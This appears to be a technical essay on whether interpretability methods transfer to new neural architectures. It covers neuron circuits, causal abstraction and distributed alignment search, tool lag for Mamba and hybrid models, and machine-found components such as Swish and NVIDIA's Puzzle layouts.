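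Losing the MLP neurons would be more serious, because recent work suggests they explain a model's behavior better than many researchers thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features for building circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. The main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons or features by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average values. A good circuit preserves the model's preference for the right verb when only that circuit is kept, and removing it destroys the preference.

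Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP layer's output, where the second matrix has already mixed what the neurons computed into the stream's coordinates. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons used these outputs to represent neurons, which made SAEs look better. When they also estimated each unit's effect more accurately, neurons did as well as SAE features, and about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect circuit.

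They then asked an instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they sorted 23 of the clearest by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

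Unlike SAE features, neurons are part of the model, so researchers can study them without training an SAE or accepting its reconstruction error. But the tasks were simple, and the circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to read easily. Neurons are also a poor way to compare architectures, because single neurons in Mamba and a similar transformer barely correlate.

An architecture could remove the neurons' basis by using a nonlinearity that scales the whole vector by a factor that depends only on its length, such as $\varphi(x) = g(\lVert x \rVert)\,x$. Rotating the vector before or after this function gives the same result, so the neurons' coordinates would be as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Designers seeking efficiency have little reason to do this, because functions that act on each number separately already take little compute.

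Arora and colleagues suggest that efficient designs may make neurons easier to use. Gated activation functions may let a layer hold more features while keeping activity sparse, and mixture-of-experts layers enforce sparsity directly. The finding that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things fits this suggestion. But Arora and colleagues did not vary the optimiser, so it is unknown whether neurons would form equally small circuits in a model trained with Muon.

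## Can causal interventions explain any architecture?

Researchers could use causal abstraction to test explanations of a network whose parts they have never seen before. They write down a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does, then search for activations that play the role of the algorithm's variables. These activations can be anywhere in the network and point in any direction. The method therefore doesn't rely on attention heads or MLP neurons, which belong to particular designs, or on the network's coordinates, which can depend on how developers trained it.

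### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start with a network $N$, an algorithm $A$ and a map $\tau$ that translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input $x$ and every way of setting some activations $Z$ to new values $z$,

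$$\tau(N_{Z \leftarrow z}(x)) = A_{\tau(Z \leftarrow z)}(\tau(x)).$$

On the left, the researcher changes the activations, lets the network finish running and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the change first, then applies it to the algorithm. The two results must match. This is stricter than requiring the same answers on ordinary inputs, because two procedures can reach the same answers by different steps.

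Researchers can't try every possible change, so they use interchange interventions, also called activation patching. Unlike in other uses of patching, the algorithm predicts what the patched network should output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes patching, circuit analysis, SAEs and steering in terms of the same theory.

### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it computes $(a+b)+c$ with an intermediate variable $S = a+b$. The researcher chooses a base input and a source input:

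| Run of the algorithm | $a, b, c$ | $S$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source | 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Base, with $S$ from the source | 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 12 |

The researcher tests the network by copying the activations that might hold $S$ from the source run into the base run. An output of 12 matches the prediction. An output of 6 would mean the copied activations made no difference, and 15 would suggest they also carry $c$.

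But 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. A network that added $b$ and $c$ first could also produce it, because $1 + (5 + 6) = 12$, and so could one that started with $a + c$. Changing the source to (4, 5, 7) helps, since the hypothesis about $S$ still predicts 12 while the other two now predict 13. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}.$$

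Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because activations that hold $a$ and $b$ separately also pass. Copying both the 4 and the 5 still leads to 12. The researcher can check for this by looking for a smaller part of the activations that carries $a$ alone.

Geiger and colleagues ran such a check on two networks, both with an IIA of 100%. The first network decided whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, and its variable for $w = x$ did not split into separate representations of $w$ and $x$. The second was a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another. Its apparent variable for "dog implies mammal" split into one representation of each word.

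### Finding where the variable is

A transformer reading "a + b + c =" could compute $S$ at the position of $b$ or of the second plus sign. An attention head would copy $a$ there, an MLP layer would do the addition, and $S$ would stay in the residual stream until a later head moved it to the equals sign. But the transformer might never compute $S$, since heads at the equals sign can collect all three numbers directly. By contrast, once a simple recurrent network has read $b$, its state is its only record of the earlier tokens, so the state must hold either $S$ or enough information about $a$ and $b$ to compute it.

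$S$ may also be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions hold it. DAS multiplies the activation vector by a rotation matrix $R$, swaps $k$ of the rotated coordinates and rotates back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top\big(D R\, h_{\text{source}} + (I - D) R\, h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the $k$ coordinates to swap and zeros for the rest. The network's weights stay fixed. For each training pair, the algorithm supplies the right output, such as 12, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the network more likely to give that output. The researcher then measures the IIA on new pairs. The original method needs a separate search for the best $k$, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns $k$.

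Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a network of two neurons that computes "p and q". The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, adds the results and subtracts 1.8. A positive total means true. Take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying the value of p from the source should change the answer from false to true. Copying the first neuron gives only −0.26, which still means false, because p is spread across both neurons. Rotating the neurons back by 20 degrees, copying the first coordinate and reapplying the rotation gives 0.08, which means true.

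### What the researcher has to supply

This procedure doesn't depend on heads, MLP layers or a residual stream, so, like ordinary patching, it can run on nearly any architecture. DAS also needs gradients, which researchers can compute for any network trained by gradient descent.

To use DAS, the researcher has to hypothesize an algorithm first and then search for where the model implements it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". DAS can give evidence against the hypothesized algorithm, but it doesn't generate a better one.

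The researcher also has to choose where to intervene. A network with 30 layers and a 10-token input has 300 places to look for a single variable, and running the layers eight times in a loop would raise that to 2,400. DAS restricts the map to rotations, which assumes that the network stores each variable in its own linear subspace. If the IIA is low, any of these choices could be the cause.

### Tests on recurrent networks

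In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used these methods to compare small transformers with two older kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, which use gates to control what their state keeps. They trained each network to read between 1 and 20 symbols and then produce the same number of response symbols.

The recurrent networks' states contained a count that rose as the symbols arrived and fell with each response, and the networks stopped when it reached zero. DAS could transfer this count from one sequence to another. Two neurons in one LSTM seemed to track the count closely, but swapping just those two gave the predicted behaviour only 39.9% of the time.

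The two-layer transformers instead worked out the count again from the earlier tokens at every step, at least when the symbols' positions gave no clue to it. When Grant and colleagues replaced the whole vector at the latest token, after the first layer, with one from another sequence, the transformers carried on with their original count. The interventions showed that the two kinds of architecture solved the same task differently.

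In a second version of the task, where the symbols to count and the responses looked the same, rotations gave low scores for GRUs. Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it. The IIA rose above 95% for the program with one count, but also for a program that keeps two counts and stops when they are equal. With the looser map, the researchers found more structure but could no longer tell which of the two programs the GRUs used. The map still didn't fit every program, since a third reached only 89.4%.

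Some networks need a nonlinear map. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat up to nine random tokens and looked for a subspace holding the token at each position. Their version of DAS succeeded on every test when the state had 1,024 numbers but never when it had 64, although the smaller network repeated 97% of sequences perfectly.

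The small GRUs stored tokens at different scales, much as the number 7.32 stores three digits. No direction isolates one token, because every direction passes through all the scales. Csordás and colleagues designed an intervention that replaces a token at the right scale, and it worked 87% of the time in the GRUs with 64 numbers in their hidden state. They got the idea by examining the GRUs' gates, which closed gradually as the sequence went on. Researchers studying an unfamiliar architecture would also have to work out what kind of map to try.

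These networks were small and their tasks were artificial, so they provide limited evidence about large modern architectures. Sharma and colleagues patched activations in a much larger recurrent model, Mamba-2.8b, but did not propose an algorithm to compare it with.

### Flexible maps can fit almost anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm for the task. Allowing any map, as the small GRUs might suggest researchers should, would therefore make the test uninformative.

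The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. A flexible map can then identify the input (4, 5, 6) from its activation, do the addition itself to compute that $S$ is 9, and produce an activation that the rest of the network turns into 12, so the swap succeeds.

The theorem also assumes that the network solves the task, but in experiments the maps worked even on networks that didn't. Sutter and colleagues used a small invertible neural network as the map and tested Pythia language models on naming who receives a gift. The IIA reached 100% on models with random weights. Flexible maps also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million weights that could not do the task, though less accurately.

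They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss what a network stores, as in the small GRUs, but a flexible map may find an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. There is no principled rule for how much flexibility to allow.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps did poorly at first and improved roughly in step with the model's own performance, as a trustworthy method should. But the researchers could not formally justify preferring linear maps, and even these sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. The restriction is also harder to defend for a new architecture, because nobody yet knows how training stores variables in it.

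Another reply is that a real explanation should hold on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. A researcher could run this test on any architecture and also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well, the trained network's score is weak evidence about what training produced.

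### The dispute over dormant paths

Linear maps can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can activate a path that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three neurons take the values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and it computes the output as $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. Neuron 1 changes with the input but has no effect on the output, and neuron 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so only neuron 3 carries the input to the output.

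Now patch from the source $x = 5$ into the base $x = 1$:

| What the researcher copies | Patched neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Copying neurons 1 and 2 in full changes nothing, as it should. But copying a single direction within them gives a perfect result, because the change in neuron 1 also changes neuron 2, which does affect the output. DAS searches for directions that produce the right output, so it could easily choose this one.

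Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2, again on the task of naming who receives something. Using DAS, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. An MLP layer is prone to this effect because its second matrix maps many directions among its neurons to zero. They argue that patching the residual stream is safer, and they found a direction there that passed further checks. They also argue that the effect explains why editing a fact can work in a layer that doesn't store it.

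*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the developers of DAS, accepts that such directions are common but denies that they are illusions. It attributes them to how networks spread information over many neurons. It also criticizes Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checks whether the effect survives. In the small network, neuron 3 is the right answer but fails this test, because patching it after the removal gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

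That figure depends on the vector's length, which should normally be 1 when patching along a direction but is shorter after the removal. Wu and colleagues suggest that restoring the length would make the problem worse, but with the length restored, the patch gives 5, so neuron 3 passes, and so does the misleading direction. Without the correction, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than neuron 3's result. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the test is therefore right for this network, but it doesn't make the misleading direction a good explanation, because the network never uses neuron 2 on a normal input.

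Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The IIA for the directions in MLP layers was between 0.0% and 4.2%, although the model gets 91.6% of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the gap between two names' logits shrank, and that gap can shrink without changing the model's answer. Wu and colleagues cite an IIA of about 85% for a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca, and they interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. This weakens the GPT-2 example considerably. It is still mathematically possible for a misleading direction to score 100%, as one does in the small network.

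### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a more general check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They compare the effect of patching a learned subspace with the effect of patching the whole activation that contains it. They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the small network, the two directions within neurons 1 and 2 change the output by +4 and −4, which add up to the zero effect of copying both neurons. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only when the other parts change the output in the opposite direction.

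Published results often contain such an excess. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this to the training objective, which keeps rewarding DAS for a larger effect. In one test on film reviews, they patched the last activation before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small transformer. Copying the whole activation there has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, but patching only the direction that DAS found had three times that effect. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, its results at that point came close to the whole-activation figure across fourteen models.

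IIA can hide the problem because it records only whether the answer changed, not by how much. Copying a whole activation can also understate what a network uses. When two words in a review carried the sentiment, copying the activations at either word alone had about half the effect of copying the full layer.

Even so, this comparison would be especially useful on a new architecture. Makelov and colleagues could recognise the suspicious direction in GPT-2 because other researchers had already traced the circuit by hand. Nobody would have traced such a circuit in an unfamiliar design, but researchers could still copy the whole activation.

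## How long do the tools take to catch up with a new architecture?

Researchers rebuilt many of their tools for Mamba, but the work took time, and a company can deploy a new model before the tools for it are ready. If leading architectures changed often enough, researchers might only ever have good tools for the previous design.

The table gives dates for four kinds of model. MambaLens is a software library for studying Mamba, and *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released for its own language models. "By" means the work existed by that date but may be older. A dash means the date is uncertain, not that no such work exists.

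| | Early release | Interpretability study | Circuit-level study | SAEs | Library support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | December 2023 | By April 2024 | July 2024 | Trained in 2024, but no robust public set in September 2026, according to Nagaraj and colleagues | MambaLens, 2024; TransformerLens, by 2026 |
| Hybrids | By April 2024 (StripedHyena) | By 2025 | — | By May 2026 (*Qwen-Scope*) | TransformerLens, by 2026 |
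| Mixture-of-experts | December 2023 (Mixtral) | — | — | By May 2026 (*Qwen-Scope*) | TransformerLens, by 2026 |
| Diffusion language models | — | By 2026 (DLM-Scope) | — | By 2026 (DLM-Scope) | — |

### First results and mature tools

The first results on Mamba came quickly. Gu and Dao published the model in December 2023. By April 2024, Paulo and colleagues had tried steering, lenses and probes on it, and Sharma and colleagues had traced and edited facts stored in it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso presented their partial circuit at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML that July, seven months after the model appeared.

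By then Dao and Gu had released Mamba-2, in May 2024, so the first circuit study of Mamba described a design its inventors had already revised. Endy and colleagues presented attention knockout for both versions at a conference in 2025, about a year and a half after the original model came out.

SAEs show most clearly how slowly the tools matured. In September 2026, 33 months after Mamba appeared, Nagaraj and colleagues wanted to compare its features with those of the transformer Pythia. For Pythia, they downloaded a ready-made SAE from SAELens, a public library. For Mamba, they trained their own because they considered none of the public SAEs for its middle layers robust enough.

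Wang and colleagues had trained SAEs on every layer of the same Mamba model in 2024, so the delay wasn't technical. A usable set of SAEs may have existed two years later, despite one team's complaint. But researchers who can't find a tool they trust have to build their own, and each team gets slightly different features.

Tools may catch up with a successor to the transformer faster than they did with Mamba. Developers mostly used Mamba layers inside hybrid models, so few people needed good tools for pure Mamba models. An architecture used in the most popular chatbots would attract far more researchers.

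### A developer that released its own SAEs

SAEs arrived much sooner for Qwen3.5, a recent hybrid according to Alibaba Cloud's release announcement, *Qwen3.5*. The version with 9 billion weights has 32 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one gated attention layer, each with an MLP, according to Qwen's documentation. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention with a fixed-size state. The Qwen team released the first Qwen3.5 model on 16 February 2026 and smaller ones on 24 February and 2 March, according to its news list (Qwen, 2026).

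*Qwen-Scope* followed in May. It covers every layer of seven models, three from Qwen3 and four from the newer Qwen3.5. Two of the seven use mixture-of-experts layers. The release contains 14 groups of SAEs, with 544 SAEs in total across all layers. The largest SAEs have about 128,000 features each.

The SAEs for this hybrid came two to three months after the Qwen3.5 models. That is the most favourable count, because Qwen3.5 uses the architecture of Qwen3-Next, which the same team released in September 2025, about eight months before the SAEs. The team also had advantages that outsiders lack. It could start before the public release, it had the computing power, and it trained the SAEs on its own private pretraining data.

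The collection is also narrow, because all of its SAEs read the residual stream and none reads the state inside the Gated DeltaNet layers. Qwen3.5 keeps the residual stream, which is probably why one training procedure worked for both series. In the 9-billion-weight model, each Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 heads, and in the standard design each head keeps a table of 128 by 128 numbers. This comes to about 524,000 numbers per layer, while the residual stream has 4,096 at each token. Whatever a layer reads out of its state enters the stream, where an SAE can pick it up, but information stored for later may not appear there until the model uses it.

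Most of the demonstrations use the older Qwen3 series. Deng and colleagues steered Qwen3 models, and they detected toxic text in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B by checking whether any of a few chosen features was active. In English, this rule had an F1 score above 0.90. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers also used Qwen3-8B to find gaps in safety training data, and they worked on reducing unwanted switches between languages in Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Their experiment on benchmark redundancy used 26 checkpoints, but they don't say which models these were. They don't name a Qwen3.5 model in any of the demonstrations.

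They did test a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, but too rarely for ordinary reinforcement learning to correct it well. The researchers found features that become more active during these loops and amplified them to deliberately produce one repetitive answer in each group of sampled answers. Training on these groups reduced repetition much faster than ordinary training did. This is good evidence that residual-stream SAEs can be useful on a mixture-of-experts model, but there is no comparable evidence for the hybrids yet.

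The largest Qwen3.5 model in the collection has 35 billion weights, while the first one Alibaba released has 397 billion. Six of the seven sets are for base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. Researchers who want to study the strongest Qwen3.5 model, or most of the chat versions, still have to train SAEs themselves or hope that features from a related model carry over.

### Getting access to the values

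To apply any of these tools, researchers first need software that gives them access to a model's internal values. They usually attach hooks to the model's code. A hook is a small function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes its computation, and can save or replace the result.

TransformerLens originally had its own version of every model. Its maintainers rewrote each new architecture to fit a single shared implementation, so that a researcher's code for one model also worked on the next. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, this made new architectures laborious to add. MambaLens avoided the problem by copying the TransformerLens interface for Mamba alone, so a researcher can load a model and store its activations with nearly the same commands. It came out of the work on the Mamba circuit, which *Ophiology (or, how the Mamba architecture works)* says began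 as a project at MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers.

Version 3 of TransformerLens leaves the developer's code as distributed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face and adds an adapter that records which parts are the attention layer, the MLP, and so on. Writing an adapter takes much less work than rewriting a model. The library covered roughly two dozen model families at version 2 and 48 architectures, including Mamba and Mixtral, when the new system shipped.

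A third library, nnsight, works with almost any model written in PyTorch, the standard programming framework, so researchers can use it on a new architecture immediately. It lets them read or change what goes in and out of each part of the model. But they have to learn the names and layout of each model's code, because nnsight doesn't translate them into common terms as TransformerLens does.

| | How it handles a new architecture | Main limitation |
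|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens, before version 3 | Maintainers rewrite the model | Slow to extend |
| TransformerLens 3 | Someone writes an adapter | The new parts have to fit common categories |
| MambaLens | Covers only Mamba | Someone has to repeat the work for other designs |
| nnsight | Wraps the existing code directly | Researchers have to learn each model's layout |

Official support can also be partial. The TransformerLens adapter for Qwen3.5 treats attention as optional because three in four layers lack standard attention. It also switches off the step that folds layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights, which researchers rely on when they analyse weights alone. In the alpha version of hybridlens, a small library for hybrids, the functions for loading a model, training an SAE and steering a component are placeholders that raise an error when called.

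### What else takes time

Hooks can't reach a value that the code never stores. Developers speed up their models with kernels, programs written for a particular kind of chip, which often merge several steps into one. Gu and Dao's kernel for Mamba keeps the state in the chip's fast memory while it runs and passes on only the output. A researcher who wants the state at every token has to run slower code that computes the steps separately. Storing every state also usually takes 32 times as much memory as storing the stream, because a Mamba layer has twice as many channels as the stream has coordinates and each channel has a state of 16 numbers.

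Some tools need new mathematics before anyone can program them. To use attention knockout on Mamba, somebody first had to work out what "blocking attention" means in a model without attention, so more software engineers would not have shortened this part of the delay much.

Every new model needs newly trained SAEs, even when the architecture stays the same. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models on 14 data-centre GPUs. They covered every layer of the two smaller models, at the residual stream and at the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. When they published, they had covered only nine of the 36 layers in the 8-billion-weight model, and only at the residual stream. Replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction generally harmed its predictions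 more at the attention outputs than at the residual stream or the MLP outputs. This suggests that an SAE recipe tuned on residual streams may not work as well on a DeltaNet state.

Which models researchers choose to study may matter more than any of these factors. MambaLens had been available for about two years when Nagaraj and colleagues wrote that interpretability research was still mostly about transformers. Researchers prefer models that other people use and study because this makes their results easier to compare and more likely to be cited. Even Paulo and colleagues, who set out to test tools on new architectures, left out the hybrid StripedHyena 7B because its attention layers put it outside their definition of a recurrent network.

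### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how the delay interacts with the pace of change. Suppose that useful tools take $L$ months to arrive after a new architecture does, and that the leading architecture changes every $T$ months. The share of time in which the leading architecture has useful tools is

$$\text{covered share} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{L}{T}\right).$$

If tools take $L = 10$ months to catch up with an architecture that is used for $T = 24$ months, researchers have tools for 14 of those months, or 58% of the time. If $T = 6$, the share is zero because the architecture is replaced before its tools are ready. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured a general value for $L$ or $T$.

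| Delay ($L$) | Change every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, roughly Qwen3.5's wait for SAEs | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 10 months | 58% | 17% | 0% |
| 33 months, Mamba's wait for robust public SAEs so far | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula assumes that tools are useless until month $L$ and fully adequate afterwards, that everyone adopts a new architecture on the day it appears, and that every change is equally disruptive. It also assumes that researchers start from nothing each time and never get faster.

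Most of these assumptions are too pessimistic. Probes and patching, for example, work on a new design almost immediately. If half of the useful tools carried over at once and the other half took 10 months, then on average 79% of the tools would be available if architectures changed every 24 months, and 50% if they changed every 6 months. Companies also keep older models in use for a while, so tools that arrive late can still be useful. AI systems might shorten both $L$, by building tools, and $T$, by designing architectures.

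The formula is too optimistic for tools that depend on the individual model, because it counts only new architectures. The Qwen team released Qwen3-Next in September 2025 and Qwen3.5 five months later, with the same pattern of layers. An adapter for one needs few changes to work on the other, but each SAE fits one layer of one model. For SAEs, $T$ was five months even though the architecture hardly changed, and a three-month delay would leave a covered share of 40%. *Qwen-Scope* has no SAEs for Qwen3-Next.

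## Have machine-found components already entered transformers?

Transformers already use several small machine-found components. Many current language models use an activation function that an automated search found in 2017, and NVIDIA has released models whose layer layouts a program chose. Both came from neural architecture search, in which people define a set of options and a program tests combinations of them. They provide the closest we have to a record of how interpretability tools perform on machine-made designs.

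### Swish

In 2017 the usual activation function (the nonlinear step inside a layer) was ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) looked for a better one. They listed functions of one number, such as $x^2$, $\sin(x)$ and the sigmoid, and ways to combine two numbers, such as addition and multiplication. Their program built candidates from these and tried every one in the small search spaces. In the largest space, which had about $10^{12}$ possibilities, a recurrent network learned by trial and error which candidates to propose. They scored each candidate by the accuracy of a small image network trained with it for 10,000 steps.

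They chose a function that they named Swish:

$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x).$$

Here $\beta$ is either fixed or learned. Like ReLU, Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, but its output dips slightly below zero in between. On the image benchmark ImageNet, replacing ReLU with Swish raised a small network's median accuracy from 73.6% to 74.9%. In the larger Inception-v4, the change made almost no difference.

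Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that Swish with $\beta = 1$ is the same function as SiLU, which Mamba also uses. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had published SiLU eight months earlier, in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The list of combinations given to the search program included $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1) \cdot x_2$, so the program only had to use the same input for $x_1$ and $x_2$. More complicated candidates consistently did worse than simpler ones.

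### From Swish to SwiGLU

Swish alone did little for transformers. In a translation model, Ramachandran and colleagues found that Swish with $\beta = 1$ beat ReLU on all four test sets, but only by 0.1 to 0.7 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, trained a transformer to fill in missing text and found no gain from Swish by itself. He got an improvement only when he combined it with a gate, an older human invention that multiplies two projections of the same vector. The result is SwiGLU:

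$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}} h) \odot W_{\text{up}} h\big).$$

This layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer used a third fewer neurons to keep the model the same size. His error measure was log-perplexity, where lower is better:

| MLP layer | Error |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 |
| Swish | 1.683 |
| Gate with no activation function (bilinear) | 1.648 |
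| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gate with GELU, a function designed by people | 1.633 |

Without Swish, the gate still provides about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU, and replacing Swish with GELU works just as well. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found the same pattern, with Swish alone matching the unmodified transformer at 1.865 and SwiGLU reaching 1.806.

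Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and credited it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood. Even so, SwiGLU became the most widely used gated layer, and *Prox* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

### Squared ReLU

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave its search much more freedom. The search built whole transformer layers from basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication, with no ready-made attention operation. But 78% of random programs of the same length as a transformer's broke down within five minutes of training, so the researchers had to start the search from copies of the transformer. They evolved about 25,000 candidates.

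The winning program, Primer, needed about a quarter of the training compute to match a T5 transformer with 500 million weights. It also contained clutter, such as a step that multiplied hidden states by −1.12. After testing the changes separately, So and colleagues discarded the useless ones and recommended two. One replaces $\max(0, z)$ with its square. The other adds a short convolution that mixes each query, key and value with those at the two previous positions.

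Squared ReLU has not displaced gated layers, which *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) calls the default in deployed language models. Squared ReLU would cause interpretability researchers little trouble, because each neuron still responds to one input direction and never gives a negative output. The convolution is harder to work with, because if a researcher blocks attention to one token, the keys and values at the next two positions still contain traces of it. Mamba's convolution causes the same problem.

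### Layouts chosen by search

NVIDIA has used search on a much larger scale to make finished models cheaper to run. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama 3.1 70B, a transformer with 80 layers. In each layer, the search could keep the attention, reduce its separate sets of keys and values from eight to four, two or one, replace it with a single linear map, or remove it. It could also keep the MLP at full width, shrink it to one of six smaller widths, replace it with a linear map, or remove it. These $6 \times 9 = 54$ choices per layer allow $54^{80}$, or about $10^{138}$, different networks.

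Nobody could train them all, so Bercovich and colleagues trained each replacement part separately to imitate the original part. They scored each part on quality, speed and memory use, and used an optimisation program to find the best combination within set speed and memory limits. They then trained the assembled model to imitate the original model.

The result, Nemotron-51B, kept 98.4% of the parent's benchmark accuracy and generated text up to 2.17 times as fast. The program left layers 16 to 42 at full capacity and made most of its cuts in the layers before and after them. The same method produced a 49-billion-weight model and, with further changes and training, the 253-billion-weight Nemotron Ultra, which began as Llama 3.1 405B.

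The practice continues. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes using a newer search method to cut a mixture-of-experts model from 120 to 74 billion weights. *LLMForge* (2026) cites another example, Jet-Nemotron, a 2025 language model whose developers call their method "post neural architecture search".

The Puzzle models should be fairly easy to study with existing tools. Every replacement part had to accept and return vectors of the original size, so the models still have a residual stream. A linear map is also simpler than the attention it replaces, since it moves no information between tokens. The final training rewarded the new model for keeping its hidden states close in direction to the parent's. Probes and SAEs made for Llama might therefore still work on Nemotron-51B, and this would take little effort to test.

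The main drawback is that the layers can differ from one another. NVIDIA's own software for running models was written for attention layers that all had the same number of keys and values, so the engineers had to change it. Interpretability code written in a similar way would need changes too.

### What gating did to neurons

The gate, which people designed, complicated interpretability more than any of the machine-found parts. An ordinary neuron compares the residual stream with one input direction. A gated neuron uses two, and its activation is

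$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot h).$$

The layer then adds $a$ times the neuron's output direction to the stream. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates, with $w_{\text{gate}} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{\text{up}} = (0, 1)$:

| $h$ | $\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h)$ | $w_{\text{up}} \cdot h$ | Gated neuron | ReLU neuron with direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
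| (2, 1) | 1.76 | 1 | 1.76 | 2 |
| (2, −1) | 1.76 | −1 | −1.76 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.27 | 1 | −0.27 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.27 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 |

If the output direction promotes the word "review", this neuron promotes it in the first row and suppresses it just as strongly in the second. A researcher who collected only the text with the highest activations would miss the suppression.

The sign is also partly arbitrary. Reversing both $w_{\text{up}}$ and the output direction changes 1.76 to −1.76 but doesn't change the layer's output. More generally, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying $w_{\text{up}}$ by a constant and dividing the output direction by the same constant changes the gradients of these weights without changing what the network computes. The size of a weight's gradient is therefore a poor measure of a neuron's importance.

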